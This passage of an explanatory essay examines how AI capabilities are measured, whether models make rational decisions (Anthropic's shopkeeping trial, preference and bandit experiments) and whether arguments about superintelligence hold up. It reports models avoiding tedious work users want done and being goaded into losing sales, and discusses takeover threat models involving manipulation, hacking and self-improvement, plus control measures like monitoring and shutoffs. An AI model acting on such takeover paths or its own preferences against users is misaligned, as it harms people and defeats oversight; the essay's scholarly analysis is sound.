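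The average score's result of 0.50 is weaker evidence against a general score than it seems, because an average assigns every question the same chance of success and so can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. A fairer comparison would include a method that combines one ability score for the model with one difficulty rating for each question, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for whole benchmarks. The main comparison doesn't include one. Zhou and colleagues also report that six of their scales predict about as well as all 18. Several scores may therefore predict better than one, but it isn't clear by how much.

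Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, claims about 88% accuracy in forecasting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will do on new tasks. This may be a misreading of the 2025 paper, in which the forecasts for those two models score 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, but 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. These scores also aren't percentages of correct forecasts. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so someone who always forecast success for it would have been right 71% of the time.

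The forecasts were often worse for models that reason step by step before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the forecasts scored 0.85 on familiar tasks but only 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because few of their questions were hard enough to make such models fail. If so, their method needs harder questions whenever models improve, as ordinary benchmarks do.

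### What else predicts skill

Some of a model's strengths follow from how its developers built it. Among the 15 models, larger ones did better on the knowledge scales. Those that reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics and at picking out relevant information. More surprisingly, they also did better at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this. A model should also do better on material that its training covered well, but outsiders can rarely check what the training covered, and the atypicality ratings are only a guess at it.

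Automatic feedback also seems to matter. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks at which AI agents have beaten human experts, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. In each task, a program can score every attempt, so an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep whatever raises the score. Developers can also use these scores to train the next model. No program can check whether an agent has chosen a good research question or whether its evidence is enough to answer it.

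AI reviewers might eventually provide this feedback, since the agents, in their own reviews, found many of the same faults as the human experts. But both papers deserved rejection, so we don't know whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. Persuasion also doesn't fit the pattern very well. Researchers can measure whether someone changed her mind, but only by asking her, which is much slower than running a program.

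Longer tasks are harder because there are more chances to go wrong. A model that gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right about 60% of the time (0.95^10) and fifty in a row about 8% of the time, even though the sums are equally hard. This is why Zhou and colleagues rate volume separately from reasoning.

That calculation assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The research agents worked on their engineering for days and made many mistakes, but they could fix them because a crashed program is hard to miss. A bad research idea is harder to notice because it doesn't produce an error message. Task length therefore predicts failure better when the model can't tell that it has made a mistake.

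### When one number is enough

A general score works well for choosing between models of very different strength, if the work resembles the benchmarks. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the weakest model answered 10% of the questions correctly and the strongest 84%, so choosing between them wouldn't require a profile with 18 numbers.

A general score helps much less when two models' scores are close. Llama-3.1-405B got 68% of the questions right, and a DeepSeek model with only 14 billion parameters, which reasons step by step, got 70%. The patterns in the profiles suggest that the larger model should know more and the smaller one should reason better. You might want the larger model for questions about drug side effects and the smaller one for arranging a complicated timetable, but their overall scores don't show this difference.

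An average score also doesn't show how difficult a problem a model can solve. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones. Since both are called reasoning tests, a customer needs to know how hard the questions were as well as the score.

For work unlike any benchmark, it is safer to try the system on real examples, with the software it will use. This takes more examples than people tend to expect. A system that handles 20 cases without a mistake could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, because a system that fails that often has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.

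## Do more capable AI systems make better decisions?

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The instructions, which Willison quotes in a post also called *Project Vend*, told the AI shopkeeper, Claudius, to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius lost money, and Anthropic says employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

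Claudius, like the mathematician at the roulette table, may have lost money for any of several reasons. It may not have known that the cubes cost more than it was charging, it may have cared more about pleasing customers than about profit, or it may have wanted a profit and still agreed to a price it knew was too low. Only the last would be a failure of instrumental rationality, because Claudius would have knowingly acted against its own goal.

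More capable models know more, so they should make fewer mistakes out of ignorance. But they might still have unstable goals or fail to act on what they know. Researchers have investigated this mostly with artificial choices, which are easier to interpret than the decisions a model makes while running a shop for a month.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models, the strongest of which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Then they asked each model which of two events it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times per order.

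The researchers then looked for numbers that would reproduce the answers. Models don't always answer the same question in the same way, so each event x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The better these numbers predict choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the model's preferences. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

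Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a horse, and a horse to a parrot. Answering by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models produced one in less than 1%.

A harder test is whether a model values a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, at its expected utility. Larger models came closer to doing so, including when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, to value a Democratic victory in 2028, a model has to consider how likely each candidate is to be the winner.

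Consistency is a rather low bar for good decisions. A program that always picks whichever event comes first alphabetically will never have cyclic preferences, though it would probably fail the test with gambles. Coherent preferences can also be terrible. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### Does the format decide the answer?

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with GPT-4o. When all four answers favoured one country's people over the other's, the model again ranked the countries. When the researchers added "no preference" as a fifth answer, GPT-4o chose it every time. In a separate survey, reversing the order of the answers often changed models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

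Other models also choose neutral answers when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models reply that they had no preference or that it depends, and these replies made up 48% to 100% of their stated preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and put them in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were highly correlated across all these versions. They also found that models sometimes choose "A" whichever event it stands for, and argued that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as a 50–50 split, and doing so made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

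This is a good reply about wording, but every rewording still forced the model to choose. A woman who thinks two jobs are equally good might always pick the one nearer home when made to choose, so a forced choice can make a tie-breaker look like a strong preference. On the other hand, GPT-4o may say "no preference" about human lives because its developers trained it to, and still favour one group when it acts. Asking more questions won't settle this, so it helps to look at choices that have consequences for the model.

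### Choices that the model has to live with

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tested 20 models, the strongest of which were GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and required them to perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions, mostly from Quora, and answered one question from each pair. More capable models tended to make fewer cyclic choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The correlation between cycles and a general capability score was −0.67.

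Some models tended to choose an option because of its position on the page. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60. There was a similar trend when models chose between work tasks from 44 occupations, but removing the seven most biased models left a correlation of only −0.25, which was not statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models because they think choosing an option by its position is incoherent, whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model that keeps answering "A" when the options are swapped as indifferent between them. If they are right, the cycles this produces aren't evidence of confused goals, and the trend for work tasks is weak. But if the model is being incoherent, averaging over both orders hides some of the incoherence. How much coherence appears to rise with capability therefore depends partly on which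 interpretation researchers use.

More capable models also avoided tedious work more. When models could choose between a task and a version twice as long, they were more likely to pick the shorter one if the task was sorting alphabetically than if it was inventing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. A user who wants a long list sorted might therefore be worse off with a model that pursues its own preferences more consistently.

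A model may also choose consistently between outcomes without doing better work for the ones it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing about the outcomes. They preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

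The models could have done better work, since entries written after an appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without one. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse. The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed, but the harmful offers affected them anyway, perhaps because developers train models to avoid helping with harm. Still, if a model wanted the outcomes it ranked highly, we'd expect it to put in at least a little more effort for them.

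### Knowing the best action and not taking it

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used bandit problems to study the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. For example, a model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from ten buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own hidden average. The model has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

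One standard strategy, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score that includes a bonus for uncertainty. A common version is

score = average reward + √(2 × ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose that after 20 presses, red has paid an average of 0.6 over 15 presses and blue 0.3 over 5. Red scores 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23 and blue scores 0.3 + 1.09 = 1.39, so the next press should be blue. An untried button has an unlimited bonus, so the strategy tries every button once before it repeats any.

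Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. But according to the results section, even when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the figure in the paper's introduction is 64%).

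Greed isn't always a mistake, however. On the last press, there is no point in trying a button just to learn about it. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, the larger Gemma models lost less reward than the UCB strategy. But if a model is instructed to follow the strategy and works out which button comes next, pressing a different one is still a mistake.

Larger models were somewhat better. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter version tried 40% of them on average, while the 9-billion and 27-billion versions both tried 65%. The 27-billion version did almost as well as UCB when the researchers made it try every button first, so it could use the information but didn't gather enough of it on its own.

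Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, narrowed the gap. The researchers trained the two smaller versions on their own reasoning and the rewards that followed. Both then lost less reward, and the smallest tried about half the buttons. Rewarding it for trying new buttons raised the share to 70%. Training also raised its average score at noughts and crosses against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1.

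All the models in the study are small and date from 2024. Developers have since used reinforcement learning heavily on their leading models, so the gap may be much smaller now, but this experiment doesn't measure that change.

### Erratic mistakes and consistent ones

A model that makes different mistakes each time probably isn't pursuing a hidden goal very effectively. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure how much of models' error is of this kind. They usually had a model attempt each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

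error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the target, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the target is 10 and a model answers 7 four times. Its average is 7, so bias² is 9 and the variance is 0. If it answers 7, 13, 7 and 13 instead, its average is 10, so the bias is 0 and the variance is 9. The mean squared error is 9 in both cases. The researchers' measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first set of answers and 1 for the second.

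The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing bugs in real software, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they applied a similar formula to the probabilities the model assigned to each option.

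The share of error due to variance was higher on questions that took more reasoning. These questions were also harder, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern, because among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more erratic, though about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on easy and hard questions. As model size increased, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend that the researchers call noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias shrank faster than variance, as if they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

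Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction goes well beyond what they measured, which was the share of error due to variance. That share can rise even when variance falls. For example, if bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the share due to variance rises from 40% to 67%, even though both kinds of error fall.

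Bias also isn't the same as having a wrong goal. A model with a false belief about chemistry will repeat the same wrong answer even if its goal is to answer correctly. A model whose goal is to answer incorrectly could give a different wrong answer each time. If it rotated evenly among the three wrong options of a four-option question, a third of its error would count as variance under one of the paper's formulas, even though every answer fit its goal.

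It isn't clear that long reasoning causes erratic answers, either. People also take longer over questions when they are unsure. When models had a larger reasoning budget, the share due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that long reasoning may be a symptom of uncertainty.

The researchers acknowledge another limit. Their tasks have clear right answers, and they don't think the models' training rewarded anything other than those answers. They worry that when training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors will dominate as models improve. For example, an AI shopkeeper whose training rewarded friendliness might consistently give away tungsten cubes.

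Averaging several answers to the same question also reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers. This works for exam questions, but not for selling a particular item, which a shopkeeper can do only once.

### Some biases shrink and others grow

A few of the biases that human rationality tests check for have counterparts in AI systems. Schmied and colleagues found that their smallest model tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its record of the game, even if that action earned low rewards. After many repetitions, it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest version. The largest model avoided most of this bias but was still greedy, meaning that it favored the best action it had found so far over trying others.

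Impatience seems to go the other way. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum between one and 60 months later. The choices of larger models fitted a hyperbolic curve better, in which the present value of money is

value = amount / (1 + k × months)

Suppose k is 1. Then $1,500 in a month is worth only $750 now, so the model takes $1,000 today. If both payments are a year further off, they are worth about $77 and $107, so it chooses to wait for the $1,500. But when the year is up, it will switch to the $1,000. An exponential curve, which reduces the value by the same proportion every month, never produces such reversals.

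Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that a hyperbolic curve gives a lot of weight to the distant future. Hyperbolic discounting is also a well-known form of inconsistency in people, for example when they plan to save money and then spend it. The models may have learned the pattern from human writing. The experiment didn't test whether the models' choices would change over time, and it included no model released after 2024.

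Irrelevant context can also change a model's judgments. *Randomness, Not Representation* asked models to play a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach and compare cover letters. The letters differed on six cultural traits, and the role changed the models' preferences on three of them, although it shouldn't affect which letter is better. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be less easily swayed.

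### Why results can't identify the failure

Project Vend's later results show how hard it is to judge decisions by their outcomes. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, though it could still be manipulated and made legal errors. Anthropic says weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But Anthropic had also given Claudius software for keeping track of customers, and it kept changing the setup. Better models probably helped, but we can't tell from the profits how much. These models are about a year old or more, so the trial is a poor guide to how well the best current systems would run a shop.

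Simulations allow fairer comparisons, because every model can start with the same stock and customers. *Vending-Bench* (2025) has models run a simulated vending machine. Each step is simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over long periods. A later version lasts a simulated year, and researchers have since built simulated supermarkets and online shops. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so some newer tests also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

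Even a single simple decision can have several explanations. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, use medical diagnosis as their example. If p is the chance that a patient has a disease, diagnosing it is better than ruling it out when

p × cost of a missed case > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with a disease. It may have estimated a 60% chance of disease and weighted a missed case and a false alarm equally. It may have estimated only a 15% chance but weighted a missed case ten times as heavily, which justifies the diagnosis because 0.15 × 10 is more than 0.85. Or it may have estimated 15%, weighted the errors equally, and chosen badly. Learning later that the patient was ill doesn't tell us which of these happened.

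Yamin and colleagues therefore asked models for the probability separately. They then estimated which costs best explained each model's decisions across many patients, and checked how often its decisions matched those costs. They tested GPT-5 with two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models were fairly consistent, but all of them did poorly at describing the costs that explained their decisions and at adopting different costs when the user asked.

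This method still requires an assumption about how models make mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for occasional lapses, in which a model chooses at random. But if a model's choices depart from its own estimates in the same direction every time, as Gemma's did when it avoided untried buttons, the error will look like an unusual preference.

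Experiments can separate some of the possible causes of a bad decision. Anthropic could have asked Claudius before each sale what the tungsten cube had cost. If it didn't know, and telling it stopped the losses, ignorance was probably the problem. If it knew the cost, predicted the loss and sold the cube anyway, that would rule out ignorance, but Claudius might have either failed to act on its goal or preferred to please the customer. Researchers could investigate which by removing the customer's pleading and checking whether Claudius still sold at a loss.

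## Do arguments about superintelligence use the word in more than one sense?

An AI system can score well on benchmarks and still run a shop badly, as Claudius did. This makes it harder to say what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, which usually means an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task.

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom starts from the fact that humans dominate the planet because of what our brains can do. The fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed us in general intelligence, our fate might likewise depend on them.

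*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction from a university seminar, divides the argument into several claims. One is that even an early superintelligence would have the means to control the world's resources, including people. Another is the orthogonality thesis, that a system's abilities don't determine its final goals. The last is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and ensuring their own survival.

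### Three meanings in one book

A serious objection to Bostrom's argument is that he uses "intelligence" in three ways. When he defines superintelligence, he means performance across virtually all the mental tasks that interest people. When he discusses how fast AI could improve, he treats intelligence as a single quantity that rises. When he argues that an intelligent machine could have any goal, he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to instrumental rationality.

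According to this objection, none of the three meanings makes all his claims plausible. A machine that is better than us at every mental task can persuade people and plan strategy, but it can also reflect on moral dilemmas and its own desires, so it seems unlikely to devote itself to something absurd like making paperclips. A machine that is only good at planning might well make paperclips, but it might not be able to persuade anyone. A machine that has a very high value of a single quantity, such as an IQ score, might be useless at designing better AI.

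*Machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of the book, also complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence, though it says he does define superintelligence.

The objection is weakest on paperclips. A machine could write a superb essay on why a universe full of paperclips would be worthless and then go on making them, because it can understand an argument without being moved by it. People with a deep knowledge of literature and moral philosophy have held monstrous views. A machine that did revise its goals might reach a conclusion we would hate, for example that life contains too much suffering to be worth continuing.

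The worry about persuasion and strategy is more serious. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Being good at planning doesn't obviously make a system good at all six.

### Skills within indirect reach

Bostrom was aware of this gap. He warns readers not to think of an AI as a very clever person, and says that an AI with an enormous IQ score might be able to answer test questions but "not much else" (quoted in a reader's notes on the chapter, also titled *Superintelligence*, 2020). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the same chapter, he also expects AI systems to have very different sets of skills.

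His answer to the problem is what he calls indirect reach. A skill is within a system's direct reach if the system has it now, and within its indirect reach if the system could develop it. An AI that was very good at AI research but had no social skills could develop them. *Superintelligence 5* explains a similar argument Bostrom makes about kinds of superintelligence. One kind thinks as we do but much faster, and another consists of many minds working together. Either could use its advantage to develop the other kind.

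He defines the word differently in different chapters, but he isn't simply confusing its three meanings, because indirect reach gives him a reason to move from one to the next. That reason is a claim about how easily machines can learn, so it needs evidence.

The claim is most plausible for AI research. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't have beaten Kasparov, but they built something that could. Similarly, an AI researcher with poor social skills might build a charming chatbot. The other superpowers don't lead to new skills as directly, although they may make up for missing skills. A very persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it, and one that was good at making money could hire them.

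### The steps from test scores to power

Most of the evidence about current AI systems comes from tests, so an argument that starts from this evidence needs an extra premise for each step from high scores to power over the world.

| Starting point | Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Very high scores on mental tests | Effective pursuit of goals | The system has fairly stable goals and acts on what it knows |
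| Effective pursuit of goals | Mastery of strategy, persuasion and hacking | It has these skills already, or can learn them before anyone stops it |
| Mastery of strategy, persuasion and hacking | Power over the world | It has enough access, resources and time, and its opponents can't stop it |

In people, scores on cognitive tests and on rationality tests correlate at about 0.5, but we can't assume they do in machines. The language model Gemma, for example, often worked out which button to press and then pressed another. A model that only answers exam questions may also have no lasting goals. Developers can train models to carry out long projects, but evidence that they can do so should come from the projects rather than from exams.

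Pursuing goals effectively doesn't automatically bring new skills either. Suppose the mathematician who gambles and can't negotiate becomes perfectly rational overnight. She stops playing roulette, but she still can't negotiate. She will know this, so she might take lessons or pay someone to negotiate for her. Rationality makes up for a missing skill only if the person can learn it or get help from someone who has it.

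### Does self-improvement require a single quantity?

Bostrom also argues that an AI good at designing AI could improve itself, which would make it better at improving itself, and so on. People call this an intelligence explosion. He treats the speed of improvement as the effort that goes into it divided by how hard further improvement is. If the AI does all the work, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence I, and the difficulty R stays constant, then

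dI/dt = I / R

If R is one year, I doubles about every eight months, which is 0.69 of a year.

Critics object that there may be no such quantity as I, only a variety of abilities that someone would have to improve separately. They think the history of AI consists largely of such separate improvements. But several abilities can also grow exponentially together. Suppose that skill at chip design, C, and skill at programming, P, each help the other to improve:

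dC/dt = P and dP/dt = C

If both start at 1, both double every eight months, just as I did. The AI's skill at negotiation might not improve at all.

A more serious problem is that some abilities might hold back the rest. Suppose that progress also requires judgement about which experiments to run, that this judgement stays at 1, and that the speed of progress depends on the weakest of the three abilities. Then C and P each rise by only 1 a year, reaching 6 after five years instead of 148. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were uneven in this way, doing the engineering well and the research badly.

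The argument for an intelligence explosion requires the AI to improve at everything AI research depends on, but it works even if intelligence is not a single quantity.

### Intelligence as a bundle of correlations

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), defends talk of an intelligence explosion without claiming that intelligence is a single thing. He thinks most concepts are bundles of useful correlations. When we say the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother, we mean that he has a stronger grip and would beat her at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights. We use one word because these abilities usually go together. Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger may be too close to rank, because one might hit harder and the other lift more, but "strength" is still a useful word.

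Alexander thinks intelligence is similar to physical strength. Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. SAT verbal and math scores correlate at 0.72, about the same as the 0.76 correlation between grip strength in the left and right hands.

Alexander also thinks that chess skill and IQ are related, but not very closely. He mentions that Kasparov, who became famous only for chess, scored 135 on an IQ test. That is higher than about 99% of people score, but lower than some professors do.

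His evidence about AI is that making models bigger and training them on more data has improved many abilities at once. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this the Bitter Lesson, because using more data and computing power has repeatedly worked better than researchers' attempts to program understanding into machines.

Alexander then describes a "strength explosion", in which steroids are kept in a box with a very tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it can take them and become stronger still. Nobody needs a theory of the essence of strength to understand this. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at designing chips could help build a bigger AI. He says this shows only that the idea of an intelligence explosion makes sense, not that one will happen.

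The main objection is that his examples are too similar. Both sections of the SAT require people to read questions and reason about them. A "football quotient" could combine a written test on the rules with a test on the pitch. Among people, the two scores would probably correlate a bit, since those who play tend to learn the rules. But GPT-4 would have done very well on the written test and couldn't have taken the one on the pitch. Its abilities were uneven even on tasks that didn't require a body. In 2023, it could pass a bar exam but had no long-term memory with which to look after a client.

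On this view, people's abilities correlate because nearly everyone has the same basic equipment, including eyes, long-term memory and language. AI systems can lack whole parts of this equipment, so asking whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car makes little sense.

Defenders of Alexander reply that people's abilities correlate because differences in how well neurons work probably affect every part of a person's brain at once, not because everyone's brain has the same parts. Computing power and software efficiency could have the same effect in AI systems. The defenders add that developers have recently made progress mostly by making models larger and training them on more data, not by adding separate parts.

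The studies of AI benchmarks support both sides. Language models show a strong general factor, and model size explains part of it. But those studies didn't include self-driving cars, so they can't show that the factor extends to systems built in very different ways.

Strength is also an example of a concept that is useful for some questions but not others. Knowing that Tyson is stronger than most people helps us guess whether he can open the box, but not whether he can pick its lock. To predict that an AI will be good at hacking or strategy, we need to know how closely those skills correlate with the ones someone has tested. We can't learn that from a correlation between the two sections of the SAT.

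### Is general intelligence one mechanism?

Some people who worry about AI make the bolder claim that general intelligence is one distinct mechanism that a system either has or lacks. They compare it to Turing completeness in computers. Given enough memory and time, a Turing-complete computer can run any program that any other computer can, but one that falls just short of Turing completeness can't, no matter how fast it is.

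The supposed mechanism has two parts. One represents any new situation, however unlike earlier ones, and the other uses that representation to make plans. Someone who hears the rules of a new board game can work out some tactics before playing it, whereas other animals seem to learn mostly from trial and reward. The mechanism always works towards some goal, which can be anything.

If this is right, nobody could build a system that is brilliant at science but incapable of scheming. Inventing a new branch of mathematics requires working and planning with unfamiliar ideas, and a system that can do this can also invent ways to deceive people.

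It would also make test scores a poor guide. A model can solve a problem by fitting it into a method it already has. For example, if a prompt says that a made-up word stands for −1, a model can do sums with the word by using its existing method for handling variables. With enough stored methods, a model could answer nearly any test question without the general mechanism. A model in which the mechanism had just appeared might score about the same as one without it, because it would still rely mostly on its stored methods. Those who made this argument in 2023 thought that the language models of the time lacked the mechanism, but admitted that they couldn't be sure from the models' answers.

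One weakness of the comparison with Turing completeness is that the threshold is very low, and ordinary computers passed it decades ago. Programs that combine planning with very general ways of representing the world have also existed for a long time without becoming especially capable. Perhaps minds have no such threshold and differ only in how well they represent things.

A gradual improvement can also look like a threshold. Suppose that each idea a system has leads, on average, to r further ideas. One idea then leads to a total of

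1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

ideas, including itself. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. At 1 it has no limit. A system that improved steadily would seem to take off suddenly, although nothing new had appeared inside it.

Evidence from people also suggests that someone can be very good at one skill without being equally good at another. Mathematicians score higher on average than other people on tests of autistic traits, which is some evidence that a talent for mathematics doesn't come with an equal talent for manipulating people. A defender could reply that all mathematicians have the mechanism and differ only in how they use it. But then an AI could also have the mechanism and still be very bad at lying, at least for a while.

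### Learning without an agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer and writer on advanced technology, argues in *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* that "intelligence" combines learning with competence. We call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults intelligent for what they can do.

In a person, learning and doing always happen together, but AI developers usually separate them by training and testing a model before releasing it. This lets them control what the model learns and check the result. Drexler therefore thinks it is a mistake to imagine an AI that rewrites itself as it works.

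He also thinks of intelligence as a resource, not a being. One AI system proves theorems and another designs proteins, and companies can run millions of copies of each. Together, these systems might be able to do everything a superintelligence could, without forming a single agent that wants anything. Even self-improvement would consist of many separate research tasks, with AI systems doing more and more of them.

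This is a good objection to the step from high scores to effective pursuit of goals. A collection of services can have extraordinary abilities without any plan for using them. But Drexler argues that developers could build such a collection, not that they will. In a footnote, he accepts that powerful agents are possible and would pose a security challenge, though he thinks they would add surprisingly little value. A company might disagree if it wanted a system that could run a project for months by itself. And if AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, they could learn fast as a group even if no single model changes after its release.

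### Intelligence and power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that he once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that this would make the most powerful politicians the most intelligent people in the world. Patel says that by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

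Legg and Hutter's definition is less open to this objection, because it puts every agent in the same set of environments. Stalin controlled an army and a secret police force. To compare his intelligence with a physicist's, we would have to give them both the same starting position, many times over. But the objection applies to anyone who defines intelligence as getting what you want and then concludes that a very intelligent AI will get what it wants. That conclusion is true by definition, so we can't use it to work out whether an AI that is superb at science will gain power.

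Patel thinks intelligence alone may not make an individual powerful. A president is powerful mainly because millions of people accept the government's authority, not because he is an unusually good schemer. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although Britain grew powerful from having many people like him. Patel also says a person's IQ predicts her income only modestly, while a country's average IQ strongly predicts how well the country does. This comparison is weaker evidence, because rich countries can also afford better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores. Patel expects companies run by AI to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than one AI to outwit the world.

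One reply is that an AI could get Britain's advantage without a country. Thousands of nearly identical copies of it could share goals and cooperate better than people do. A single system might also combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's understanding of people, a combination rare in one person.

Another objection to the step from skill to power is that much of the world doesn't speed up when you think faster. A physicist may have to wait for a machine to run, or for a shipment of rare metal. If a fifth of a ten-year project is waiting, even instant thinking leaves two years, so the project can be at most five times as fast. Better thinking might reduce the waiting too, for example by finding an experiment that doesn't need the metal, so the real limit may be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

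Other people can also limit what intelligence achieves. Among a king's 100 million subjects, a million may be braver and cleverer than the cleverest of his ten sons, yet one of the sons will inherit the throne. An AI could make millions of persuasive phone calls at once, but the people it calls may have their own AI systems that block the calls.

Defenders answer that these examples compare one person with another, when the relevant comparison is between people and other animals. They argue that charm and leadership depend on the brain as much as algebra does, which is why a chimpanzee couldn't become a king, and that people overcame lions through intelligence rather than physical strength. On this view, an AI could be as far beyond a politician as the politician is beyond a mouse.

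The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and note that people have far more of it than their distant ancestors did, though their brains are much the same. The difference comes from knowledge and tools. This shows that people with similar brains can have very different amounts of power, but it doesn't refute the comparison with animals, since chimpanzees had just as long and didn't develop comparable technology.

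Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable. They think we should focus on preventing capable systems from gaining power, for example by giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it and building in an automatic shutoff. They contrast this with the view that AI will inevitably become powerful, so our only hope is to give it the right goals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say a long causal chain connects better AI to effects on society, because AI does good or harm only once people use it.

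They also claim that AI won't be more intelligent in any useful sense than people who have AI to help them. They expect few important tasks to be like chess, where a human with a chess computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. As a test, they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

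The experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters suggest that human persuaders are further from the limit of persuasion than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. But their prediction may still be right, because changing someone's opinion is easier than getting her to harm herself. They wouldn't count a test in which people give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give willingly.

People might also hand over power voluntarily. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. If that happened, the executives would keep their formal authority, but the AI would make the choices. Rules about access wouldn't prevent this, because the executives would have granted the access themselves.

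### Realists and pluralists

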